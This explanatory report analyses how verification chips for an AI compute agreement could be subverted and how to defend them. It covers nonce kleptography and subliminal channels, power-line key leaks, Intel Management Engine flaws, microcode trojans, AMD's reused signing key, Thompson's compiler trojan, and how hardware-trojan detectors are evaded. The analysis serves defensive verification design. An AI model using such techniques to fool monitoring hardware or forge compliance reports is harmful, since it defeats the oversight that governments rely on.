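where x is the private signing key, k is the nonce, h is a number that anyone can calculate from the signed report, and z is part of the signature. An outsider knows z and h but has one equation with two unknowns. Someone who also knows k can solve it: x = (z − k) / h. If the key is 23, the nonce 58 and h is 7, then z is 219, and (219 − 58) / 7 gives back 23. Real signatures use huge numbers and wrap-around arithmetic, but the solution works in the same way. ECDSA, a widely used US standard, combines the numbers differently and has the same weakness.

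A single predictable nonce is therefore enough to reveal the signing key. Suppose each report contains a random serial number, and the chip gets both that number and the nonce from a generator like Dual EC. The attacker uses the serial number to find the generator's state, calculates the nonce and solves for the key. Repeating a nonce also exposes the key, because two signatures with the same nonce k give two equations for the same two unknowns, k and the key.

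Predictable nonces also occur by accident. Anthropic's vulnerability report *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* (2026) describes a software library whose nonces came from a generator that relied on JavaScript's ordinary random function, which is not meant for security. A government caught with a similar flaw in its chip could say it was a mistake, and that might be true. The drawback for an attacker is that anyone who discovers such a flaw can use it, whereas only the holder of d can use the backdoor in Dual EC.

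With the key, the Prover could forge reports. Sending a fresh random challenge wouldn't help the Verifier, because the Prover could sign that too. The Prover would still have to block the chip's genuine reports, or the Verifier would receive two conflicting accounts of the same period. Blocking them may not be difficult, since the Prover runs the building, unless the Verifier guards the cable. A Verifier that stole the key could forge evidence of a violation, and the Prover would have trouble showing that the chip had never signed it.

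Someone who already knows x can also use the equation to calculate k from each signature, so a chip can put a secret message in k. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this kind of hidden communication in the 1980s and called it a subliminal channel. A Verifier that wanted to spy could get 32 bytes per report from a 256-bit nonce. If 100,000 chips each sent one report an hour, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take about 36 years, but at one report a second it would take less than four days. Limiting the number of reports would therefore protect a model well, but not an encryption key, which fits into a single nonce.

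### Leaks through the power supply

A chip can also leak its key without putting anything in the report. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2009 with the 100-gate power attack on an encryption circuit, which the A2 team cited as a forerunner. Using a technique from spread-spectrum radio, the trojan makes the chip's power use rise and fall very slightly in a long pattern that looks random, and reverses the pattern when the key bit is 1. Someone who knows the pattern can line up the power measurements with it and average out the noise, but the signal looks like noise to anyone else.

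Averaging measurements reduces noise by a factor equal to the square root of their number. If the signal is a hundredth as strong as the noise in a single clock cycle, then after averaging over a million cycles it is ten times as strong as the remaining noise. A chip that runs at a billion cycles a second completes a million cycles in a thousandth of a second, so recovering a 256-bit key at one bit per million cycles would take about a quarter of a second. Real instruments would probably need longer, but a Prover can wait.

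Unlike a kleptographic leak, this one is also readable by an inspector who finds the extra gates and works out the pattern. The Verifier could counter the leak by filtering the power supply and keeping the Prover's instruments away from the enclosure. Adding electrical noise would only make the attacker average for longer. Cankaya and colleagues treat leaks through power lines and heat as outside the scope of their network tap.

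### Taking away the chip's choices

Deterministic nonces are one defence against leaks in the signature. The chip calculates each nonce from the report and the private key instead of choosing it at random, so the same report always produces the same signature. Inspectors can load a test key into a sample chip, have it sign thousands of reports and compare the signatures with those from trusted software. Any difference would show that the chip does not sign as specified.

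This check works only while the inspectors know the key. Once the chip is in service, nobody outside it should know the key, and without it inspectors can't tell a properly calculated nonce from one the chip derived from some other secret. Getting the same signature twice for the same report proves little, since a malicious calculation can be just as repeatable. A trojan could also calculate nonces properly until a trigger indicated that the test was over.

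Deterministic nonces also create a risk when an attacker has physical access to the chip. The attacker requests a signature on the same message twice and disturbs the second calculation, for example with a brief drop in voltage. If the disturbance changes h but not the nonce k, the attacker can compute the key from the two signatures. Engineers can prevent this with hedged nonces, which mix fresh randomness into the nonce calculation, but the chip can then choose a value that affects the nonce again.

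Another approach is to let both parties contribute randomness. Cankaya and colleagues do this for certain fields in network traffic that must be unpredictable. The Prover's and the Verifier's devices each commit to a number, fixing it in a form that hides it but prevents later changes. They then reveal the numbers and combine them. Neither side can steer the result if the other chose its number honestly.

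A signing nonce is more difficult because it has to remain secret. The chip can commit to one share of the nonce, receive a second share from outside and add the two. Whoever supplied the second share can use the mathematics of the curve to check that the chip used the sum, without learning the chip's share. If the Prover supplies the second share and keeps it secret, a Verifier can no longer read messages hidden in the nonces. It is harder to stop the Prover from stealing the key, because a Prover that can predict the chip's share needs only the outside share to work out the nonce, and from it the key. The Verifier would therefore have to supply the outside share from its own sealed device beside the chip. That device might as well sign the reports too, so that a forger would need two keys.

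Even then the chip could send a few bits by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips could leak about 1,000 bits a day this way while answering users. That would be slow for stealing a model but enough to leak about four 256-bit keys a day.

Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature for each report and key, so a chip can't leak its key by choosing among valid signatures. The chip still has to generate the key, however, and an attacker who can predict the generator's output can work out the key without a leak. A foundry could make the generator predictable just by altering the doping of some transistors. *Cliptography* presents a signature scheme that nobody can forge even if an attacker has subverted all of its algorithms, including the one that generates the key. That result covers only the algorithms' outputs,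 so a chip that used the scheme could still leak its key through the power supply.

### Constants that anyone can recalculate

The obvious protection against another Dual EC is to derive every constant by a public method that leaves nobody with a secret. For example, a designer can choose a text or number as a seed, hash it and turn the result into a point, so that nobody knows how the point relates to P. The inventors at the Canadian company Certicom, who had found the backdoor by January 2005, described this remedy in a patent application.

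Publishing the seed isn't always enough, as a long dispute over other NSA constants shows. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, including P-256, which Dual EC also uses. A published seed determined each curve, but the NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. The hash function prevented the NSA from choosing a curve directly, but it could in theory have tried enormous numbers of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. One NSA employee remembered making the seeds from a joke about giving colleagues a raise, but nobody could find a sentence that produced them.

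Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) traced the unexplained seeds to an ordinary random number function that someone had started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seed for P-256, for instance, was the 1,842nd that the function produced after it was started on 16 August 1997.

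This makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange outlined a way to steer the choice towards a hypothetical class of weak curves by choosing among about 10<sup>21</sup> possible seeds, or 70 bits of freedom. Valsorda calculates that the NSA had barely 30 bits, or about a billion possibilities, even if it could pick any second in 1997 and 1998. Oddly, about half of the seeds that should have qualified are missing from the published list, but Valsorda's estimate already allows for this.

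The finding does not clear Dual EC. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) had already pointed out that the curve seeds and the Dual EC constants are different things. But the finding does show that an innocent choice remained under suspicion for 26 years because nobody had written down how it was made. Parties to an AI agreement could avoid this by generating their constants together, with each side contributing to the seed. They would need to agree on the method first, since a party that can try out many reasonable-looking methods can still influence the result.

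### When the flaw is in the mathematics

All these defences assume that the signature scheme itself is sound. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their tests of unreleased AI models had separately exposed flaws in cryptographic algorithms that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government, but did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies coordinated with the government to calm fears about encryption.

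Private knowledge of such a flaw can work like a backdoor. If the flaw made it possible to forge a verification chip's signatures, a government that knew about it could forge reports from a chip that its rival had designed, manufactured and taken apart. Inspectors would not detect this, because the chip would contain nothing to find. The companies have not said whether their discoveries affect signatures, and they see no immediate threat to the public. But if the United States and China made an agreement now, one government would know about weaknesses that the other might not.

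A secret mathematical weakness is less reliable for its owner than the backdoor in Dual EC, because any sufficiently capable researcher might rediscover the weakness, while only the holder of d can use the backdoor. Anthropic and OpenAI note that labs outside the United States also do research. In the first half of 2027, they are moving their own systems to NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

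A verification chip may not be able to switch algorithms so easily. If its signing circuit is fixed in silicon, switching requires a new chip, and if firmware can replace the algorithm, whoever controls the firmware gains power over the reports. Signing each report with two unrelated algorithms from the start would give some protection, because a forger would have to break both. Both parties could also keep dated copies of every report as it arrives. Someone who broke the signatures later could then forge new reports but not rewrite the old ones.

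## The Intel Management Engine and firmware that only the vendor controls

A vendor that controls a chip's firmware can subvert the chip without hiding anything in its circuits. The vendor keeps a private signing key, and the chip installs any firmware signed with that key. Inspectors might take apart a sample of verification chips, read the firmware and find nothing wrong. Years later, the vendor could sign an update that undercounts training runs, and every chip would accept it.

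The vendor could also aim an update at a single device. Many chips have a unique serial number, so the vendor can write firmware that misbehaves only on the chip with a chosen number. More simply, the vendor can send a malicious file to one customer and the ordinary file to the others. Inspectors who study the ordinary file will learn nothing about the malicious one, and a later update can overwrite the evidence.

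A government that orders the vendor to sign firmware has the same power as the vendor, and so does a thief who copies the update key. But the key has a legitimate purpose, because almost every complex chip needs repairs after it leaves the factory. That makes it harder to object to than an unexplained constant like the one in Dual EC.

### The computer inside the computer

The best-known firmware of this kind runs on the Intel Management Engine, a small processor separate from the main one. The engine is part of the chipset, which connects the main processor to the rest of the computer. Intel has built the engine into most of its chipsets since 2008, according to the digital-rights group EFF. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* (2017), by the security company Positive Technologies, explains that almost all traffic between the main processor and external devices passes through the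 chip that contains the engine. The engine therefore has access to almost all the data on the machine. *Intel AMT Stealth Breakthrough* (2017), a set of slides from the Black Hat security conference, adds that the engine can read all of the main memory, has a section of memory that the main processor can't see, and can use the network while the computer is shut down. Businesses use the engine to remotely repair their employees' computers and reinstall their software.

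Petrie and Aarne mention the engine as a closed-source, obfuscated relative of the guarantee processor. The two are closely alike, since each is a small processor that monitors a larger one and runs only software that someone other than the machine's owner has approved.

Outsiders struggled to find out what the engine does. Intel keeps the code secret and signs it, so owners can neither read nor replace it. In version 11, Intel also compressed the code and did not publish the tables needed to decode it. Three researchers at Positive Technologies reconstructed the tables and could then unpack the code. They still could not read the code that runs first, which is stored in permanent memory inside the chip, so they had to infer it from pre-release firmware they found on the internet.

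Owners can't simply remove the engine either, because it starts the main processor. A volunteer project wrote a tool that deletes most of the firmware, but some computers then shut down after about 30 minutes. About 650 kilobytes of firmware have to stay in version 11, compared with 90 kilobytes in some earlier versions.

Two serious flaws became public in 2017. The first, announced in May, let attackers bypass the password for remote management. On machines where a company had set up this feature, a remote attacker could do anything the company's own technicians could. In response, EFF asked Intel for documentation, a way for customers to audit the code, and either an off switch or a minimal version that outsiders could check.

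Ermolov and Goryachy (2017), in *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, then described a flaw that let them run their own programs on the engine. They knew of only one earlier flaw in 12 years that allowed this. The engine's signed code read a configuration file that Intel had not signed, and an attacker could alter that file to take control of the program reading it. To do so, the attacker had to rewrite the engine's storage, for instance by attaching a programming device to the computer. This is hard for a remote hacker but not for a Prover that has the machine in its own building.

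Intel published a fix in November 2017, but the code in permanent memory allowed anyone with the same access to reinstall an older, flawed version. The researchers also used the flaw to copy out the permanent code, which they had previously had to guess at, and much of what outsiders know about the engine comes from breaking into it.

### An off switch for one customer

Intel had already built most of the off switch that EFF wanted. The Positive Technologies team found a field labelled "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable" in configuration files for computer manufacturers. HAP was an NSA-linked US government programme for trusted computers. When the team changed this one setting, the engine started the computer as usual and then stopped before launching its main functions.

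Intel confirmed the connection. It told Positive Technologies that equipment manufacturers had requested the change for a customer evaluating the programme. Intel said it had done only limited testing of the change and did not officially support it. The researchers believe government agencies wanted to reduce the risk of leaks.

The HAP setting shows that a vendor can accommodate one government's security concerns in a product without telling its other customers. It does not show that the NSA knew of a backdoor, because an agency with no inside knowledge would also want to switch off a secret, networked processor that it didn't need. The protection is also incomplete, since HAP leaves the permanent code, the core of the operating system and the start-up program running. Ermolov and Goryachy found their flaw in the start-up program, so HAP did not remove it.

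The Management Engine had at least one more undocumented mode, intended for use during manufacturing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel ME's Undocumented Manufacturing Mode Suggests CPU Hacking Risks*, Apple shipped laptops with this mode still on and fixed the problem after Positive Technologies reported it.

Intel denies that the engine is a backdoor. TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor* quotes Steve Grobman, a chief technology officer at the company, as writing that "Intel does not put back doors in its products". He added that they give Intel no access to a computer without the user's explicit permission. The article's author was inclined to believe him but still called the engine a backdoor, reasoning that it offers a way around normal authentication.

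That definition would include many ordinary remote-management tools. As of late 2024, nobody had publicly shown that Intel had deliberately planted a hidden backdoor in the Management Engine. That October, the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the state, alleged that systems embedded in all Intel processors were vulnerable to NSA backdoors. CNN's report on the allegation (2024) gives no example of one. Intel's China unit responded that it had always put product safety and quality first.

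The researchers' work makes it less likely that Intel put a crude backdoor into the versions they examined. It can't rule out a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake, or a signed update that Intel sent to only a few machines.

### Trojans in microcode

Microcode is a layer below ordinary firmware. It breaks a processor's more complicated instructions into simpler internal steps, and vendors update it to correct errors in chips they have already sold. The updates go into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so the computer has to reload them each time it starts.

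*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) describes how to write microcode updates for AMD processors from 2003 to 2013, which did not check the updates' signatures. One update planted a trojan in the division instruction. Division worked normally unless a program divided one chosen number by another. The processor then skipped a byte and executed commands that the attacker had disguised as harmless numbers. A web page could trigger this in Firefox. A second trojan made encryption software produce an error, or run slightly slower, when a particular value appeared, and an attacker could use either effect to recover the private key.

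These trojans need no change to the silicon, so an inspector who compared the chip with its layout would find that they match. The vendor can also write the trojans years after manufacture, when it knows what software the target runs. *On the Design and Misuse of Microcoded (Embedded) Processors* found that this knowledge matters because microcode controls almost the whole processor but contains no information about the software's purpose. On a general-purpose computer, it is hard to tell which of billions of additions is worth corrupting, but a verification chip would run one program that the vendor might well have helped to write.

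Newer processors accept only signed microcode. According to Koppe and colleagues, Intel has signed its updates since 1995 and AMD adopted strong protection in 2011. Signing prevents outsiders from loading their own microcode, but the vendor can still write whatever it likes. Intel also encrypts its updates. *CustomProcessingUnit* (2023) notes that this secrecy prevents independent auditing, though researchers have recently decrypted some of Intel's microcode.

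### AMD's borrowed key

In September 2024, a team at Google told AMD that the signature check on its microcode updates was broken. The researchers could forge updates for Zen 1 through Zen 4 processors, and AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected processors in April 2025. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's explanations.

A digital signature covers a hash of a file, not the whole file, so it is only secure if nobody can make a second file with the same hash. AMD calculated the hash with a function called CMAC, which is designed instead to let people who share a secret key check each other's messages. Anyone who has the key can alter a file and then adjust it until its hash matches the original. Every Zen processor had to contain the key to check updates, so someone who dismantled one chip could learn the key for all the others.

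Google's team got the key from a first-generation chip and recognised it as the example key printed in a NIST publication. AMD had reused it until at least the fourth generation. With this key, the researchers made their own public key that the processor accepted as AMD's. Solar Designer quotes them explaining that they could also make a new update match an existing AMD signature.

A demonstration update made the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time. It also marked each number as invalid, so that properly written software would ignore it. An attacker could leave out the mark. If a verification chip drew its signing nonces from such a source, the attacker could compute its private key from a single signed report.

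The attack requires administrator rights on the machine, which a Prover has. AMD said it had received no reports of real attacks, according to the server manufacturer MiTAC's *Security Center* (2025). Copying an example key from a manual looks like carelessness, and nothing in Google's account suggests it was deliberate. But any government that noticed the mistake first could have forged updates without AMD's help or knowledge.

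The repair took a long time to reach users. AMD sent it to computer manufacturers in December 2024, and Google kept the flaw secret until February 2025. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (April 2026) warns that a complete fix still depends on new start-up firmware from each computer's manufacturer. Machines without it can't load AMD's latest microcode. As with Intel, the security failure also let outsiders examine the vendor's code. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes how researchers now use unrepaired machines to study AMD's microcode and test their own.

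### The processors that manage Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's AI chips also contain management processors. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each chip has 10 to 40 small cores for such tasks, and that some of them run a system processor with full access to the chip, including the memory controllers. Petrie and Aarne consider these cores promising for verification because new firmware could turn them into a kind of guarantee processor without new hardware, and because an attacker would find it hard to tamper with signals that never leave the chip.

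Only firmware with the manufacturer's signature will run there, so the plan requires Nvidia's help and leaves Nvidia in control of what runs. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that firmware would be harder to audit on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor. They also report that the security code on these cores appears to have been formally verified, meaning that it has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. The proof would help against accidental bugs in that code, but it would not cover different firmware that Nvidia signed next year. A Chinese Verifier would have to rely on an American company's key, and the Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

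### Why attestation doesn't settle it

A Verifier might hope to catch a bad update through attestation. When the chip starts, it hashes each piece of firmware, signs the hashes and sends them to the Verifier, which compares them with reference values for the approved versions. AMD told users of its confidential-computing feature to use attestation to confirm that they had the fix.

Comparing a chip's firmware hash with the published value identifies the firmware but doesn't show what it does. If the vendor signs a malicious update for everyone and publishes its hash as the correct value, every chip will pass. A malicious update for a single chip would have an unfamiliar hash, so the attacker would need to make that chip report the published hash instead.

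This is possible because, although each piece of firmware in secure boot checks the next before running it, nothing checks the first. Baker and colleagues point out that the only evidence that this first piece is genuine comes from the firmware itself, so a malicious version could hide its own changes, much as a malicious compiler can. They suggest that inspectors may have to take chips apart and scan the memory that holds it.

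Koppe and colleagues similarly read the permanent microcode of an AMD processor. They dissolved the packaging in acid, polished and etched away the upper layers, and photographed the memory under an electron microscope. Each memory cell had a metal contact on its left or right that encoded one bit, and software converted the pictures into ones and zeros. They found three 30-kilobyte blocks of memory. They estimated that mapping the entire chip would have taken several months, but they could ignore most of it.

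That chip had comparatively large 130-nanometre features, and the first firmware on a new AI chip would be much harder to photograph. The method also works only on permanent memory. A microcode update disappears when the power goes off, so a dismantled chip would contain no trace of it.

A Prover can also interfere with secure boot. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb the supply voltage just as the chip checks a signature, so that it accepts firmware it should have rejected. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check. Secure boot only operates at start-up, so the Verifier also needs to know that the approved firmware is still running afterwards. Baker and colleagues propose a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, or surprise requests for attestation that the chip must answer very quickly.

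They also propose that if nobody trusts the designer's reference values, the Prover and the Verifier could create their own by simulating a correct start-up together, on a system that keeps the Prover's code private. Both sides would then have watched the process that produced the values. But they would first need a computer that both trusted, and they would still have to decide whether the firmware itself was trustworthy.

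Baker and colleagues recommend revoking the designer's signing key, which would end the designer's authority to approve firmware. The parties could then transfer that authority to the Verifier. Revocation is a common function, but it is enforced by the chip's permanent code, which the designer wrote. If that code secretly accepts a second key, the designer could still approve firmware after the first is revoked, so inspectors would need to read the code before relying on revocation. Giving the Verifier sole control of the key would be no more acceptable to the Prover, because the Verifier could sign an update that spied on the AI chip or shut it down.

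### Sharing control of updates

The natural compromise is to require approval from both sides. In the FlexHEG design, the guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have authorised it, and different kinds of update can need different approvals. This would stop a vendor from installing an update that it had signed in secret. It also gives each party a veto. In the version of FlexHEG that blocks the AI chip without regular updates, one side could disable the other's data centres by refusing to sign. The parties would need to agree in advance that the old firmware keeps running during a dispute, even if it has a known flaw.

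Joint approval of updates is only as reliable as the chip's signature check. AMD's processors would have accepted a forged update even if ten governments had been required to sign it, because the weakness was in the hash used in that check. An update can also change the rules for approving later updates, and the parties should review one that does more carefully than any other.

A second signature adds little protection if the person signing can't tell what is in the file. Vendors use a compiler to turn readable source code into the machine code they distribute as firmware. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Each party could compile the source on its own computers and sign the vendor's file only if the hashes of the two files matched. The vendor could then no longer show inspectors clean source and ship something else,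 although a compromised compiler could still insert the same malicious code into every party's copy. Vendors would have to disclose their source, which Intel has refused to do for the Management Engine. Disclosing the source for a small guarantee processor with an open design would be much less of a sacrifice.

Public logs help guard against updates made to target a single device. The vendor would enter the hash of every update in a list that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the chip would refuse any update that came without proof of an entry. Some web browsers already require such proof for the certificates that identify websites. An update could then stay out of the log only if the chip's check had a flaw. The parties would have to compare their copies of the log regularly, in case its operator showed them different versions, and they would need the update files as well as the hashes to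 examine what was installed. A log also takes effect later than joint approval, because it exposes a bad update without preventing its installation.

The most radical remedy is to allow no updates. If all the code is in permanent memory, there is no update key to abuse, and inspectors who scan a sample of chips can read everything the chips will ever run. But any mistakes in the code are permanent too. Baker and colleagues cite Apple's start-up code, where researchers found a flaw that no update could repair. A network tap that only computes hashes might be simple enough for this approach. A guarantee processor has to support new ways of training AI, so it would probably need a small permanent core that checks signatures, with replaceable firmware above it.

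As another safeguard, Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. One vendor's key would then not be enough to falsify a report. They caution that a single compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the AI chip.

When a vendor won't disclose its source code, AI now offers a partial substitute. AI agents can help rebuild readable source code from a compiled program, such as a video game. The work suits them because they can automatically check the result against the original. The same check would work for firmware. If the rebuilt source compiles to exactly the same machine code, auditors know they are reading an accurate version of what the chip runs. The part of the Management Engine that owners can't remove is only a few hundred kilobytes, so rebuilding its source would be a small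 job compared with a large game.

Auditors would first have to extract the machine code from the chip and undo any encryption or secret compression the vendor had used. They would then have to judge the code, and a planted flaw can look just like an accidental one. The flaw that Ermolov and Goryachy found, for example, came from a program that copied a file into memory without checking whether it would fit, one of the most common programming mistakes. AI can help find such flaws, and a government could require the vendor to fix them all, whether or not they were planted. But a Prover could use the same tools to find a flaw first and keep it secret.

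## Thompson's compiler, compromised design tools and bought-in circuit blocks

Two governments can compile firmware separately and compare the copies, but this protects them only if their compilers don't insert backdoors, which neither would find by reading the firmware's source code. Chip designers rely on software in much the same way, because programs turn their code into gates and wires.

### Thompson's compiler

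Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, explained how to build such a compiler in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His first trojan affected only the Unix login command. When the compiler recognised that command's source code, it produced a version that accepted either the user's real password or one Thompson had chosen, so he could log in as anyone. But even a casual reader of the compiler's source would notice the extra lines.

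An attacker can delete those lines because programmers wrote the C compiler in C and use each version to compile the next. Thompson gave a harmless example. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept a new abbreviation for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They first have to write the number in the source. Once they have compiled that source, they can replace the number with the abbreviation, because the new compiler already contains the translation. Every later compiler will contain it too, even though the number 11 no longer appears in the source.

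Thompson's second trojan survives by recognising the compiler's own source and inserting both trojans into the new compiler. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the result as the official compiler and removes the alterations from the source. From then on, anyone who uses the official compiler to compile the clean source gets another corrupted compiler, which produces a corrupted login command.

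Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes it safe to use code that someone else wrote. He added that the attack would also work in microcode, where a well-made trojan would be almost impossible to detect.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a way to catch such a compiler. Suppose the vendor supplies a compiler, A, along with its source code, and built A with an earlier copy of itself. An inspector compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T, to get a third compiler, B. B's machine code differs from A's because T translates differently, but A and B should translate any program identically because they come from the same source. The inspector then compiles the source again with B, and the result should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trojan, the match fails, because neither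 the source nor T contained it.

Wheeler proved mathematically that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers. One was GCC, which is large and widely used, and another was a small compiler that he had corrupted on purpose.

Diverse double-compiling assumes that T can compile the source and that the compiler gives the same output every time it processes the same input. Wheeler adds, in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, that T can contain hidden code as long as none of it affects this particular job. The inspector can choose T after the attacker has finished, or write a new compiler for the purpose. Each party to an AI agreement could bring its own T, so neither would have to accept the other's choice.

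A match shows only that the source accurately describes the compiler, so someone still has to read the source. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio turned out to be adding code to users' programs to report on how they ran. Double compilation wouldn't normally detect that kind of behaviour, because the vendor's own source contains it.

### When the design software is dishonest

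Chip design has more stages at which software could add something, because separate programs produce the netlist and the layout. A modern chip has hundreds of millions to tens of billions of gates, according to *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026). Reading a billion gates at one per second, without a break, would take about 32 years. An honest team could therefore publish clean code for a guarantee processor and unknowingly send a compromised layout to the foundry.

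The NSA's guide to securing programmable chips, *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), lists two ways to corrupt design software. An attacker can replace a customer's copy with a modified one, or can alter the software at the vendor during development. Comparing the copy's hash with the one the vendor published exposes a replaced copy, but not one that was already corrupt when it left the vendor.

Double compilation could check the design software, but only if the vendor disclosed the source code, and the leading commercial vendors keep theirs secret. It can't check the chip layout that the software produces. The method needs a second compilation, which is possible because a compiler's output can be another compiler that does the same job as the first. A guarantee processor doesn't design chips, so there is no equivalent second step. Two design programs given the same code will produce different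 netlists, and both may be correct.

Inspectors therefore have to compare what the circuits do, which engineers call equivalence checking. The checking software pairs each register, a small memory element, in the code with its counterpart in the netlist. It then tries to prove that the logic feeding the two registers gives the same result for every possible combination of inputs. Past inputs don't matter, because the logic between registers has no memory. Just 64 one-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, which is too many to try one by one, so checkers convert both pieces of logic into a standard form and compare those, or search for a combination of inputs that would make the results differ.

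Equivalence checking is a much stronger test than running the circuit. Suppose the design software adds logic that freezes a guarantee processor's count of operations when a 64-bit pattern appears. Random testing could take thousands of years to find the pattern, but the equivalence proof fails at the counter no matter how rare the trigger is. A similar program extracts the transistors and wires from the finished layout and compares them with the netlist.

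The checks have gaps, though. Engineers add test circuits after the code is complete, so the netlist legitimately contains parts that the code doesn't. They usually run the checker with the test mode switched off, so it could miss a trojan that works only in that mode. Designers also leave some values unspecified for conditions they never expect to occur, and the checker accepts whatever the design software fills in. The checker also assumes the standard cells are sound, so a netlist comparison can't detect the infected cells that Saravanan and colleagues built.

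The checker could also be compromised. The same few companies, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, sell both the design software and the checkers. A Chinese Verifier would have little reason to rely on one American program to check another. The Verifier could write its own checker, which is easier than writing chip design software, or require proofs in a form that a small separate program can verify.

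Another option is to run the design software again and compare the two layouts directly. The NSA guide includes reproducible builds among its measures for programmable chips. A second run with a clean copy of the software would expose a trojan that someone had added to the files, but if the vendor's own version was compromised, the software would add the same trojan again.

A second run is also expensive for a large chip. The inspectors need software licences, the foundry's confidential process data and enough computers to run the job for days or longer. Layout programs search for good arrangements by trial and error, so the result can depend on the software version, the random starting values and how the work is divided among processors. Engineers then make late corrections by hand. Unless they recorded every setting and correction, the second layout may differ from the first in millions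 of harmless places, and a trojan would be hard to pick out among them. The designers of a verification chip could avoid much of this by planning for a second run from the start, especially if the chip is small.

Even if a chip's layout matches its code perfectly, the foundry may have made something different. Checking whether a layout scanned from a real chip matches its hardware description code is an unsolved research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Wheeler thinks such a comparison is fundamentally harder for hardware than for software. He also points out that suppliers of IP cores typically forbid chip designers and manufacturers to know what is inside the cores, which creates a legal obstacle.

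### Blocks that do more than they should

A trojan in an IP core may be in the code from the start, so equivalence checking will pass a chip that contains it. The core can also meet its specification in every test and still have an extra function. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that a modern design can contain tens or hundreds of IP cores, many of them from small teams. It describes trojans that send out extra information as easier to build than those that alter existing data, because alterations tend to make something else fail. On a verification chip, this would make leaking the signing key easier than falsifying the count.

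The article describes a tool called FANCI that looks for triggers in a design without running it. FANCI relies on the fact that a good trigger almost never affects anything. For each wire, it estimates how often changing one input from 0 to 1 would change the wire's value, with the other inputs set at random. This fraction is the input's control value. For a gate that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, each input matters half the time, so its control value is 0.5. In a trigger that compares 32 bits with a secret pattern, one bit matters only when the other 31 already match, so its control value is

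1 / 2<sup>31</sup>, or about one in two billion.

FANCI tries about 10,000 random settings for each input and flags wires whose inputs have unusually low control values. In 18 designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with planted trojans, it flagged at least one wire from each trojan. Teams from the United States and Europe then tried to defeat it in a contest, and it caught all their stealthy attacks. Analysing an ordinary processor core took less than three days.

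In 2014, researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong published DeTrust, a way to evade such detection by spreading a trojan's trigger over several clock cycles. The trojan can compare the 32 bits in eight groups of four, store the eight results in registers and combine them a few at a time in later cycles. Within a group of four, each bit affects the result one time in eight, which is normal in circuits without trojans. A tool that examines only the logic between one set of registers and the next will find nothing unusual. It could follow signals through several cycles, but each extra cycle adds to the number of combinations it has to check.

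*Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* assumes that some trojans will get through and adds defences to the finished chip. One of them scrambles the data before it enters a suspect block, so that the trigger never arrives in a recognisable form. If the block squares numbers, for example, a trusted circuit can multiply the input by a random number first. To square 7, it might multiply by 3, send 21, get back 441 and divide by 9 to recover 49. A trojan triggered by the number 7 would not activate. This method needs a calculation with the right structure, which the hash functions in a network tap are designed to lack. It also needs at least one honest designer who adds the defences last. An agreement could give that role to the Verifier, but the Prover would then want to inspect the Verifier's circuits.

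### How well a recent detector works

Popryho and colleagues tested a newer detector that learns from the suspect design itself and needs no clean version to compare it with. The detector rewrites the netlist using only one type of gate, plus markers that turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. A machine-learning model then learns which connections are typical of that design. Chips contain a lot of repeated circuitry, so the model predicts most connections well. The detector ranks the gates by how poorly their connections fit the pattern, and an engineer checks the worst fits first.

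The team used 14 circuits with five trojan variants in each. On average, the top 10 percent of the ranked list contained 60 percent of the trojan gates, and the top 20 percent contained 76 percent. A randomly chosen trojan gate ranked higher than a randomly chosen normal gate 84 percent of the time.

The results behind these averages vary widely. The top 10 percent of gates contained all the trojan gates in one small circuit but only 10 percent of them in another, which is no better than choosing gates at random. In each of the six larger designs it contained 90 percent, which is oddly uniform given that their sizes differ by a factor of 700.

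An inspector doesn't need to find the whole trojan, because one suspicious gate leads to its neighbours. In one circuit of about 1,000 gates, the first trojan gate was 34th on the list. But the workload grows with the size of the chip. The largest design had 9.87 million nodes, including 171 that belonged to a trojan. The top 10 percent of the list contained 987,000 nodes, of which about 154, or one in 6,400, belonged to the trojan. The ranking also can't show that a design is clean, because some node always comes first, so the inspector has to decide when to stop looking.

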